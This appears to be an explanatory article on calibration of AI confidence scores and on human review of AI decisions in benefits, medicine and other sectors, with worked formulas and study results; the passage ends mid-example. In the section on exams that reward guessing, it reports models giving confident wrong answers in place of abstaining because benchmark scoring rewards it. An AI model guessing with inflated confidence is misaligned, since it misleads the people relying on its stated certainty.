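# Human review of AI decisions in critical sectors, and why a confident model can be wrong

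## Confidence, accuracy and human review: the basic ideas

Human review of AI decisions means having a person check an AI system's output before it takes effect, or while the system acts. Benefit offices rely on it when software selects claims for fraud investigation, hospitals when software reads scans, armed forces when software proposes targets, and car makers when software steers. Checking takes time, and few organisations can have people check everything. Many therefore use the confidence score that the system gives each output to decide which cases a person sees.

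Suppose a benefits office uses a model to label each claim genuine or fraudulent. The model labels one claim fraudulent with 97% confidence, and an official has to decide whether to check the file. If the official doesn't check and the label is wrong, a family loses its income because of a *false alarm*, a case the system flags although nothing is wrong. Confirming a correct label takes the official an hour while other claims wait. The decision depends mostly on how often the model is right when it reports 97% confidence, and on how well the official spots its mistakes.

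### Confidence and accuracy

*Confidence* is the probability a model gives, in its internal scores or in words, that a particular output is correct. *Accuracy* is the share of a batch of the model's outputs that are correct. Measuring accuracy requires checking those outputs, in this case by finding out afterwards which claims were fraudulent.

A model's confidence can be taken from its internal scores or from what it writes when asked, and the two numbers can be quite different. A model that sorts claims or images computes a score for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one; the highest is its confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, but a user can also ask it how sure it is and get an answer such as "80%". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026)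 points out that a model's internal probabilities may match its accuracy while the figures it writes do not, or the other way round. The *reviewer*, meaning the person who checks an AI output, whatever their profession, often has only the written figure.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, of which 80 should be correct. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven language models stated 88% confidence on average but answered 79% of questions correctly, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

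Good calibration does not make a model useful by itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. Conversely, a medical score may rank patients correctly by risk and still state the wrong risks. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on scores for surgical patients, gives the example of a predicted risk near 100% in a group where 75% of patients have the outcome. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports several families of image models that have both qualities.

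A well-calibrated model can become miscalibrated through *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases it was trained on and the cases it is used on. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* describes a risk model developed on English patients from before 2010. Its predictions matched those patients' outcomes but were far off for patients from after 2010. Adding a time trend to the model corrected much of the error. The benefits office would have the same problem if a recession brought in claimants of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. The screen would still show 97%, but that figure would be based on the earlier kind of claims.

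### Measuring the gap

The usual summary figure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Outputs are sorted into bands by confidence, and the ECE is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by each band's share of all outputs. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 invented outputs.

| Confidence | Outputs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of outputs |
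|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 528 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.042 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| All | 1,000 | 798 | 79.8% | | **0.072** |

The ECE is 0.072. Average confidence is 87% and accuracy is 79.8%, so overconfidence is also 7.2 percentage points. The two figures agree only because no band is underconfident. If 80 of the outputs in the lowest band were correct instead of 60, the ECE would rise to 0.092, but overconfidence would fall to 5.2 points because underconfidence in that band would offset some of the overconfidence in the others.

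A low ECE can mislead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the value depends on where the bands are drawn, and that a model can bring it close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as the confidence for every output, which in the example would be 79.8% for all thousand outputs. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give a worst-case measure, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any band, which is 0.10 in the example. But the 95% band matters more to an office that skips review of the model's most confident outputs, because the confidence figures there imply 30 errors and the model makes 72.

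Confidence figures are fairly easy to correct with a set of cases whose answers are known. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single constant chosen to fit those cases. This changes the model's confidence but not the ranking of the labels, so its outputs stay the same. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut the ECE of a road-crash model from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any predicted label. The new confidence figures do change which records a person gets to see. The correction depends on future cases resembling those used for fitting, so distribution shift can undo it. Buyers of language models may also have no published calibration figure to start from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including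 GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### What perfect calibration leaves open

Even a perfectly calibrated model would make errors that the benefits office could not identify. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call calibration a "population-level property". Out of a million decisions at 99% confidence, 10,000 are wrong, and these have the same 99% confidence as the 990,000 that are right. The 99% describes the whole million, so an official cannot tell from it whether a particular claim is one of the 10,000.

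Calibration can also hold on average while failing for a subgroup. Say the model gives 1,000 claims 90% confidence and gets 900 of them right. It gets 760 of the 800 claims from people with regular payslips right (95%), but only 140 of the 200 from seasonal workers (70%). An auditor who checks only the overall accuracy would miss this difference.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can hurt people in lending. A lender's algorithm could give every member of a poorer community the community's average chance of repaying a mortgage. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but members who would have repaid would lose their chance of a loan along with everyone else. The paper's remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a specified collection, which can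 be very large and include overlapping groups. The collection cannot include every conceivable group, because with limited data that would come close to requiring perfect predictions, so someone has to choose the groups. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compares patients by race, gender, hospital and type of payor. An office that made the same comparisons might not discover its problem with seasonal workers.

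### Where the person stands

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. At the benefits office, an official would sign every order to stop a payment. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An official would watch the software stop payments and could reverse one. Under full autonomy, the system acts and nobody supervises the individual decision, so the office would learn of a mistake when the claimant telephones.

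These labels do not specify how much the person can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that plans a car journey. The software may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver throughout, in decisions ranging from the departure time to the number of stops. Chiodo and colleagues call the first arrangement "trivial monitoring" because the person can halt the process but cannot otherwise affect the result. They consider it especially prone to fatigue and automation bias. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag.

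An official who must sign every order may formally take part in each decision but contribute very little to it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concludes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

### Review thresholds

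Most large systems send only some cases to a person. The *review threshold* is the confidence or risk score that determines whether a case goes to a reviewer. If the benefits office sets it at 95% confidence, the claim with 97% is decided without review. A model that reports a risk score needs two cut-offs, because a fraud risk of 3% and one of 97% both amount to 97% confidence, the first that the claim is not fraudulent and the second that it is. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), the system handles clear positives and clear negatives automatically and sends the uncertain cases between them to people.

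A simple confidence threshold can work very well when the model is well calibrated and the cases are familiar. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared ways of choosing cases for review, using a model that predicts which days the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. An old rule based only on the model's confidence sent 31% of days to review. A more complex estimator based on six kinds of warning sign sent 44% and had higher total costs, even though it ranked days slightly better by their risk of error.

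If a model is poorly calibrated, a confidence threshold can send reviewers too many correct outputs or let too many errors through. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a model that classifies surface defects in industrial products, with a threshold of 90%. The model sent 237 of 270 test cases to people, and was wrong about two of them. It had between 60% and 90% confidence in 223 of the 237, and was right about all 223. This model was underconfident, and its threshold would have given reviewers mostly correct outputs to check. An overconfident model lets more errors skip review. In the invented table above, a 90% threshold sends reviewers 400 outputs, which include 130 of the 202 errors, and the other 72 errors go through unreviewed.

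Even when a model's confidence scores are sound, some of its errors score too high to be sent for human review. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts such errors in models that grade other models' answers. On one benchmark, a grader called JEV 1.13 gave at least 90% confidence to 1,155 judgments, and 24 of them were wrong. That is an error rate of 2.1%, well below the 10% that would be expected at 90% confidence. Yet those 24 made up 21% of all its errors on the benchmark, and reviewers who checked only judgments below 90% confidence would have missed them.

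### When review pays

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the standard rule for setting the review threshold when the reviewer is flawless. An output should go to review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review as a share of the loss it prevents. With a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs a fifth of the loss, but not if it costs two fifths.

Actual reviewers miss errors, and they also spoil outputs that were correct. Let p be the model's true accuracy on the cases in question, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, f the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns, L the cost of an error and r the cost of review, including delay. A share 1 − p of the outputs are errors, and the reviewer removes d of them, which saves (1 − p)dL per case. A share p are correct, and the reviewer turns f of them into errors, which costs pfL. Review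 pays when the saving, less the damage, exceeds the cost of review:

(1 − p)dL − pfL > r

In an illustrative case, the reviewer catches 60% of errors (d = 0.6) and overturns 2% of correct outputs (f = 0.02), an error costs 10,000 euros, and a review costs 100 euros. If the model's accuracy is 97%, catching errors saves 180 euros per case and overturning correct outputs loses 194, so the left side is −14. Review would do harm even if it were free, because it would raise the error rate from 3% to 3.14%. If the accuracy is 85%, the saving is 900 euros and the loss is 170, so the left side is 730, more than seven times the cost of review, and the error rate falls from 15% to 7.7%. Review breaks even at an accuracy of about 95.2%.

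The benefits office does not know p. It has only the model's reported confidence of 97%, and if it puts that figure into the formula, it will decide against review. If the model is right only 85% of the time in such cases, the office gives up a net gain of 630 euros on each of them. This mistake is hard to discover because nobody opens the files above the threshold and counts the errors. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of decisions, whatever the model's confidence in them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for institutions to audit a fixed share of their logged decisions, and gives 10% as an example.

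f is easy to forget. If it were left out, review at 97% accuracy would appear to save 180 euros at a cost of 100, and would seem clearly worthwhile. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, asks organisations to record correct outputs that a reviewer needlessly changed, as well as errors caught, errors accepted and cases passed on for a further decision. Lonkar also derives a rule for when to review, which is the same condition in another form: p must be lower than 1 minus the error rate that remains after review, minus r/L. In an opinion article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim expect f to dominate in software that removes noise from photographs, where they think continuous human intervention would probably add errors.

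For a yes-or-no question, the formula simplifies further if the reviewer judges each case afresh and is right with the same probability a, whatever the model's answer. Then d equals a, f equals 1 − a, and the left side becomes (a − p)L. Ignoring the cost of review, a reviewer therefore helps only if they are more accurate than the model on the cases they review. Yu and colleagues prove the same result. For their river model, they predicted a break-even reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and the measured value was between 90% and 95%.

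How good the reviewer has to be depends heavily on p. With the illustrative costs and f at 2%, a reviewer who catches 18% of errors covers the cost of review when the model is right 85% of the time. When the model is right 97% of the time, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of errors. The share that reviewers catch in practice has to be measured in experiments, and there is no reason to expect it to stay fixed. Automation bias could well lower d in exactly the cases where the screen shows high confidence.

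L is rarely a single number either. Yu and colleagues assign a penalty of 100 to missing a dangerously warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" is then worth checking once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a prediction of "too warm" only above 33.3%, so the two predictions need different confidence thresholds. A benefits office that thinks it worse to cut off an honest claimant than to pay a dishonest one would need a stricter threshold for the label "fraudulent" than for "genuine".

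The cost of review, r, includes more than the reviewer's wages. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the delay that each review causes for other cases in the queue, so the probability of error needed to justify a check rises as reviewers get busier. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example measured only in time. Each lookup takes 3 minutes, a full check takes 27 minutes, and a missed error loses 10 hours, so a full check saves time on average once the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. An AI reviewer given these times and the true error rate mostly checked everything or nothing, and switched close to 4.5%. If the stated rate had been 2% and the true rate 10%, a reviewer using the same arithmetic would have checked nothing.

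Under distribution shift, nobody has a trustworthy value of p to put into the formula. Yu and colleagues tried a fallback in which the system assumes at least a 50% chance of error, however low its own estimate, when the input lies too far from the training data. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, the fallback flagged every day for review. This gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but that result assumes reviewers make no mistakes and have unlimited time.

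The formula also assumes that the organisation will use the model. It compares review with no review, so it can favour review of a system that the organisation would do better not to use. In the example with 85% accuracy, review is clearly worthwhile but still leaves 77 errors per thousand decisions. The EDPS considers a system deficient in design if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and believes it should stay out of production until its makers have dealt with the risks.

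## Why AI models are surer than they are right

The difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy varies with the difficulty of the question, and it tends to be largest where the model makes the most errors. The benefits office therefore can't just subtract a fixed amount from the model's confidence and use the result as p in its formula. Michael and colleagues report that eleven language models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but these averages combine tests on which the models were far too confident with others on which they were not confident enough.

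### Hard questions and easy ones

The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Southern California, preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Five are reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Six are chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

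Each model worked through six sets of questions and gave a probability that each answer was correct. Four sets came from existing tests: true-or-false trivia, science questions, reading passages from the SAT (a US college entrance exam) and logic puzzles from the LSAT (the entrance exam for US law schools). In another set, the models only rated ready-made answers, about half of them false. Claude Sonnet 4 gave those answers 96% confidence on average. The researchers created the last set, LifeEval, themselves.

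GPT-4o had 86% confidence on the logic puzzles but solved 36% of them. On the reading passages it had 79% confidence and was right 93% of the time. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the *hard-easy effect*, and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Which questions are hard depends on the model. The logic puzzles were easy for o3, which solved 97% of them with 82% confidence.

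Michael and colleagues think the effect is partly statistical. Hard questions lower accuracy directly, but they lower confidence less because confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose a model averages 80% for both confidence and accuracy, and its confidence moves half as far as its accuracy. If accuracy drops to 40% on a hard batch, confidence drops only to 60%, and the model is overconfident by 20 points. If accuracy rises to 100% on an easy batch, confidence rises only to 90%, and the model is underconfident by 10 points.

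LifeEval tests models on questions that vary only in difficulty, whereas logic puzzles and reading passages differ in other ways too. The test gives a model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and estimates the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability is calculated from US Social Security Administration mortality tables. When the prediction had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

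Reasoning models had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than chat models on LifeEval, 0.037 against 0.150. This was mainly because they were less confident, averaging 53.5% against 66.5%. Their predictions were only slightly more likely to be right, at 54.2% against 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 was the worst case. Its overconfidence rose by about 10 points with each 10-point increase in difficulty, so its confidence hardly changed as questions got harder.

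Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the mortality tables. An AI judge found strong signs of this in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. When the researchers kept only answers without such signs, the hard-easy effect remained, but those three models had at most 45 answers left each. The two Claude reasoning models had hundreds left, so they provide a cleaner test. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) on those answers were 0.037 and 0.071, compared with 0.084 to 0.270 for the chat models. The advantage of reasoning models therefore seems real, although the evidence comes mainly from two models made by one company.

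The chat models also rounded their confidence figures. On LifeEval, 91% of these figures were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. Moving a review threshold from 91% to 94% would therefore make almost no difference for the chat models.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models can be well calibrated on questions of moderate difficulty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.069 and was slightly underconfident. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had an ECE of 0.053. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2026, had an ECE of 0.344,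 worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models in the test.

The same models do much worse on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the limit of expert knowledge. The data company Scale AI measures the gaps between the confidence models state on these questions and their accuracy. It reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does because it squares them before averaging. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the company's results from February 2026. It also mentions an outside investigation that suspected errors in about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. Such errors would make models look more overconfident, because some correct answers would be marked wrong, but they are unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

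| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ConfidenceBench | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.4% | 0.46 (root mean square) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ConfidenceBench | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 45.9% | 0.50 (root mean square) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Unsolved conjectures | 10.3% | 0.513 |

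The last row comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The paper excluded 13 because a solution already existed or the statement was faulty. The model's average confidence for the other 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Some of this overconfidence arises because the model picked problems by its own estimate of success, which favors problems whose difficulty it has underestimated. The gap would probably be smaller on problems that somebody else had chosen.

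Long chains of reasoning have a similar effect. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning with rules that have exceptions and measures the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On hard problems, the score of the model Gemma-4-31B rose from 0.044 for short chains to 0.201 for long ones. A model that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25.

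*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers some evidence of progress. It reports that when language models judge other texts, the verdicts of recent flagship models agree better with their stated confidence than those of models from before 2025. A verdict can still be wrong even when it agrees with the stated confidence.

### How raw scores become probabilities

Part of the overconfidence comes from the way networks calculate and learn probabilities. To turn its raw scores s into probabilities, a classifier uses the *softmax* function:

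p(label k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

With two labels, the model's confidence depends only on the difference between their scores. If the benefits office's model scores "fraudulent" 1.75 higher than "genuine" for a claim, its confidence is 85%. Doubling every score raises the difference to 3.5 and the confidence to 97%, but the label stays the same.

Training can cause this kind of doubling. The usual training penalty for a case is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.16 when p is 85% and 0.03 when p is 97%, so a network that already labels all its training claims correctly can still lower its penalty by enlarging its scores. On new claims, of which it labels 85% correctly, enlarging the scores raises the average penalty from 0.42 to 0.55, because each error at 97% confidence carries a penalty of 3.5. Training doesn't correct this, because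 the network makes no such errors on the training claims.

Guo and colleagues observed overconfidence in image-recognition networks in 2017. Late in training, the penalty that training minimizes went up on unseen images while the error rate went down. Deeper and wider networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. Some later image models don't have this problem.

### Cases unlike the training data

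Distribution shift is another cause. A well-known example is the US hospital software company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, along with poor calibration.

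At the alert threshold studied, Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. Differences between patients may not explain the whole decline in performance, because Epic also used a different definition of sepsis when it developed the model.

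Language models have a similar problem with subjects that are rare in their training text. *MSQA* (2026) tests knowledge specific to various languages and cultures. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate overall, had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.391. Its preview version had an ECE of 0.086 on ConfidenceBench, which used four-option questions in English.

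### Training on preferences and rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. This *base model* is usually fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE), a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.131. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 0.027. The ECE of the small model Qwen3 4B rose from 0.043 to 0.242. One likely cause, which the paper takes from earlier research, is that the scoring models used in such training favour confident answers whether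 or not they are correct.

Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. A correct guess at 51% confidence gets the same reward as a correct answer at 99%. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on three Qwen3 models. On a common-sense test, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% but left the ECE at 0.148. Training the model on correct answers instead gave a lower accuracy, 81.3%, but also a lower ECE, 0.060.

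To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from the models as they were before the training. In at least 94% of the samples, the model gave its final answer a probability above 99%, whether the answer was right or wrong. The training therefore had almost no cautious responses to reinforce. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, the model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 100%. The probability of the final answer therefore measures how clearly the preceding text points to it, and a clear argument for a wrong answer also produces a high probability.

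Yaldiz and colleagues used the internal probability of the final answer, while Michael and colleagues used the confidence that models stated in words. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with the good results of reasoning models on LifeEval.

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a possible answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as a message from the user. On average, the models gave the same answer 16 to 27 percentage points more confidence when it appeared as their own. Presenting it as the user's is a simple correction, and it lowered the average ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. It made little difference for Llama 3.1 70B when that model gave a percentage or a verbal rating. The test may also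 overstate the benefit, because three of the four answers to each question were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have helped. The benefits office therefore has reason not to treat a model's check of its own label as a second opinion.

### Exams that reward guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) that this makes guessing the better strategy. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses.

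Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only if p exceeds t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a milder version, a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience that deducts one point for a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44 points out of a possible 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 points with 67% of its answers correct, which implies that about 24% were wrong and at most 9% of the questions were left unanswered. So even one of the best models gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on most of the questions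 it did not answer correctly.

### When the right answer is missing

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's confidence changes when a medical question lacks something the model needs. The researchers gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Confidence barely changed. GPT-4o's went from 91% to 90% under the strongest warning. The researchers consider this a failure, but they had not removed any details, and accuracy did not fall. GPT-5 was well calibrated on these questions, and lower confidence would have made it more underconfident.

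Their other experiment is more informative. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and the models chose it in only 16% to 38% of cases. GPT-5 chose it in 19%, although its average confidence did fall from 81% to 69%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral-7B. The patient's details were still complete, so a model that knew the right diagnosis would have found it missing from the list and might have picked the nearest alternative. The experiment shows that models usually choose a specific answer even when all of them are wrong, which is a little different from failing to notice a gap in a patient's record.

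### Remedies and their limits

In the benefits example, temperature scaling would undo the doubling by dividing every score by 2, which brings the office's 97% back to 85%. But it uses the same constant for every case, and the hard-easy effect requires opposite corrections for hard and easy cases. A constant large enough to correct GPT-4o's confidence on logic puzzles would make it even more underconfident on reading passages. The method also needs the raw scores or probabilities, which suppliers do not always release. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5. Because temperature scaling leaves the order of cases unchanged, it could not have helped Epic's model find the patients it missed.

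A user without access to internal scores can ask the same question several times and treat the share of matching answers as the confidence. If 14 of 20 runs label a claim fraudulent, the confidence is 70%. This takes 20 times as much computing as a single run, and with free text, software must first group answers that mean the same thing. The method detects errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that the model repeats. If the model learned from its training data to treat gaps in seasonal earnings as a sign of fraud, all 20 runs may agree on the wrong label.

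*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces the single label with a list of labels and guarantees a minimum rate at which the list contains the true one. Suppose the office wants a rate of 90% and has 99 claims whose outcome it knows. For each claim, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true label, and it uses the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers as its cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.96, the list for a new claim includes every label with a probability of at least 4%. A claim with 97% confidence gets one label, while a claim with 95% gets both labels and goes to an official. On average, at least 90% of the lists will contain the true label if the new claims come from the same population as the 99.

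The guarantee applies to all lists together, so it can mislead an office that acts automatically on the lists with one label. A list with both labels is never wrong, so if 500 of 1,000 claims get both, the 100 errors that the guarantee permits can all fall among the other 500, an error rate of 20%. The guarantee also does not hold separately for seasonal workers, and it no longer holds at all under distribution shift.

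Changing how a model is trained addresses the cause more directly. Yaldiz and colleagues added a second objective to the reward. It pushes the probabilities of the possible answers towards equality when the model is wrong, and keeps the answer's probability high when the model is right. On the common-sense test, this cut the smallest model's ECE from 0.244 to 0.160 at the same accuracy of 74%. Training on correct answers alone gave an ECE of 0.074, but accuracy was 69%. On a related test not used in training, the new method had the lowest ECE for two of the three models. The researchers tried only models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An office that rents a model through the internet usually cannot retrain it this way.

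A model can avoid errors by abstaining when it would be wrong. But abstention depends on the same confidence signal, so an overconfident model will abstain too rarely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite research in which training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Models also refuse for reasons other than uncertainty. In the group's own test, most refusals came when models were asked for a particular word from a well-known book, usually on copyright grounds. Each abstention also leaves a case that a person must review and decide.

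### Confidence as a ranking

A model's confidence can be far too high and still help rank cases by how likely the model is to be right. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates for the 87 conjectures had an AUROC of 0.714, so a conjecture it solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve about 71% of the time. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures (24%) with estimates of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to start with those 17. This evidence is limited, because there were only nine successes and some were based on the same argument. On LifeEval, however, the correlation between confidence and the actual probability of being right was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

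A benefits office whose officials can check 100 claims a week could therefore reasonably start with the labels that have the lowest confidence, but it could not conclude that labels above 97% need no check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that adding the same amount to every confidence figure leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a good ranking does not show how often a label with 97% confidence is wrong. The office can find that out only by checking a random sample of such claims.

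Ranking cases by a model's confidence can fail too. Almost all the responses that Yaldiz and colleagues sampled had a probability above 99%, which leaves little difference to rank them by. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was hardly more accurate when its confidence was high than when it was low. Epic's score ranked patients in Michigan only moderately better than chance.

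## Experiments on people who check AI advice

To decide whether review is worthwhile, a benefits office also has to know the share of the model's wrong labels that its officials catch (d) and the share of correct labels they overturn (f). Researchers can estimate both by giving people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. The results vary a lot with the task and the reviewer's skill, but in several experiments people accepted most of the wrong advice.

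### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating attributed to an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the other 40 ratings, 12 were deliberately wrong.

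| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. It helped a good deal when they were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of those images. The last column isn't quite d, because every image came with a suggestion, and some of the 12 images may have been hard enough that the radiologists would have misrated them without one.

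A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), does compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false alarms. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had so few readers that one unusually careful expert could have caused much of the difference between groups.

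When an AI raises a false alarm, the expert can examine the marked spot on the image and dismiss it, but when the AI misses something, the expert has to find it unprompted. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI-assisted diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer. Sánchez classes the evidence on automation bias as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because it comes from small or simulated studies.

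### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested members of the public on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

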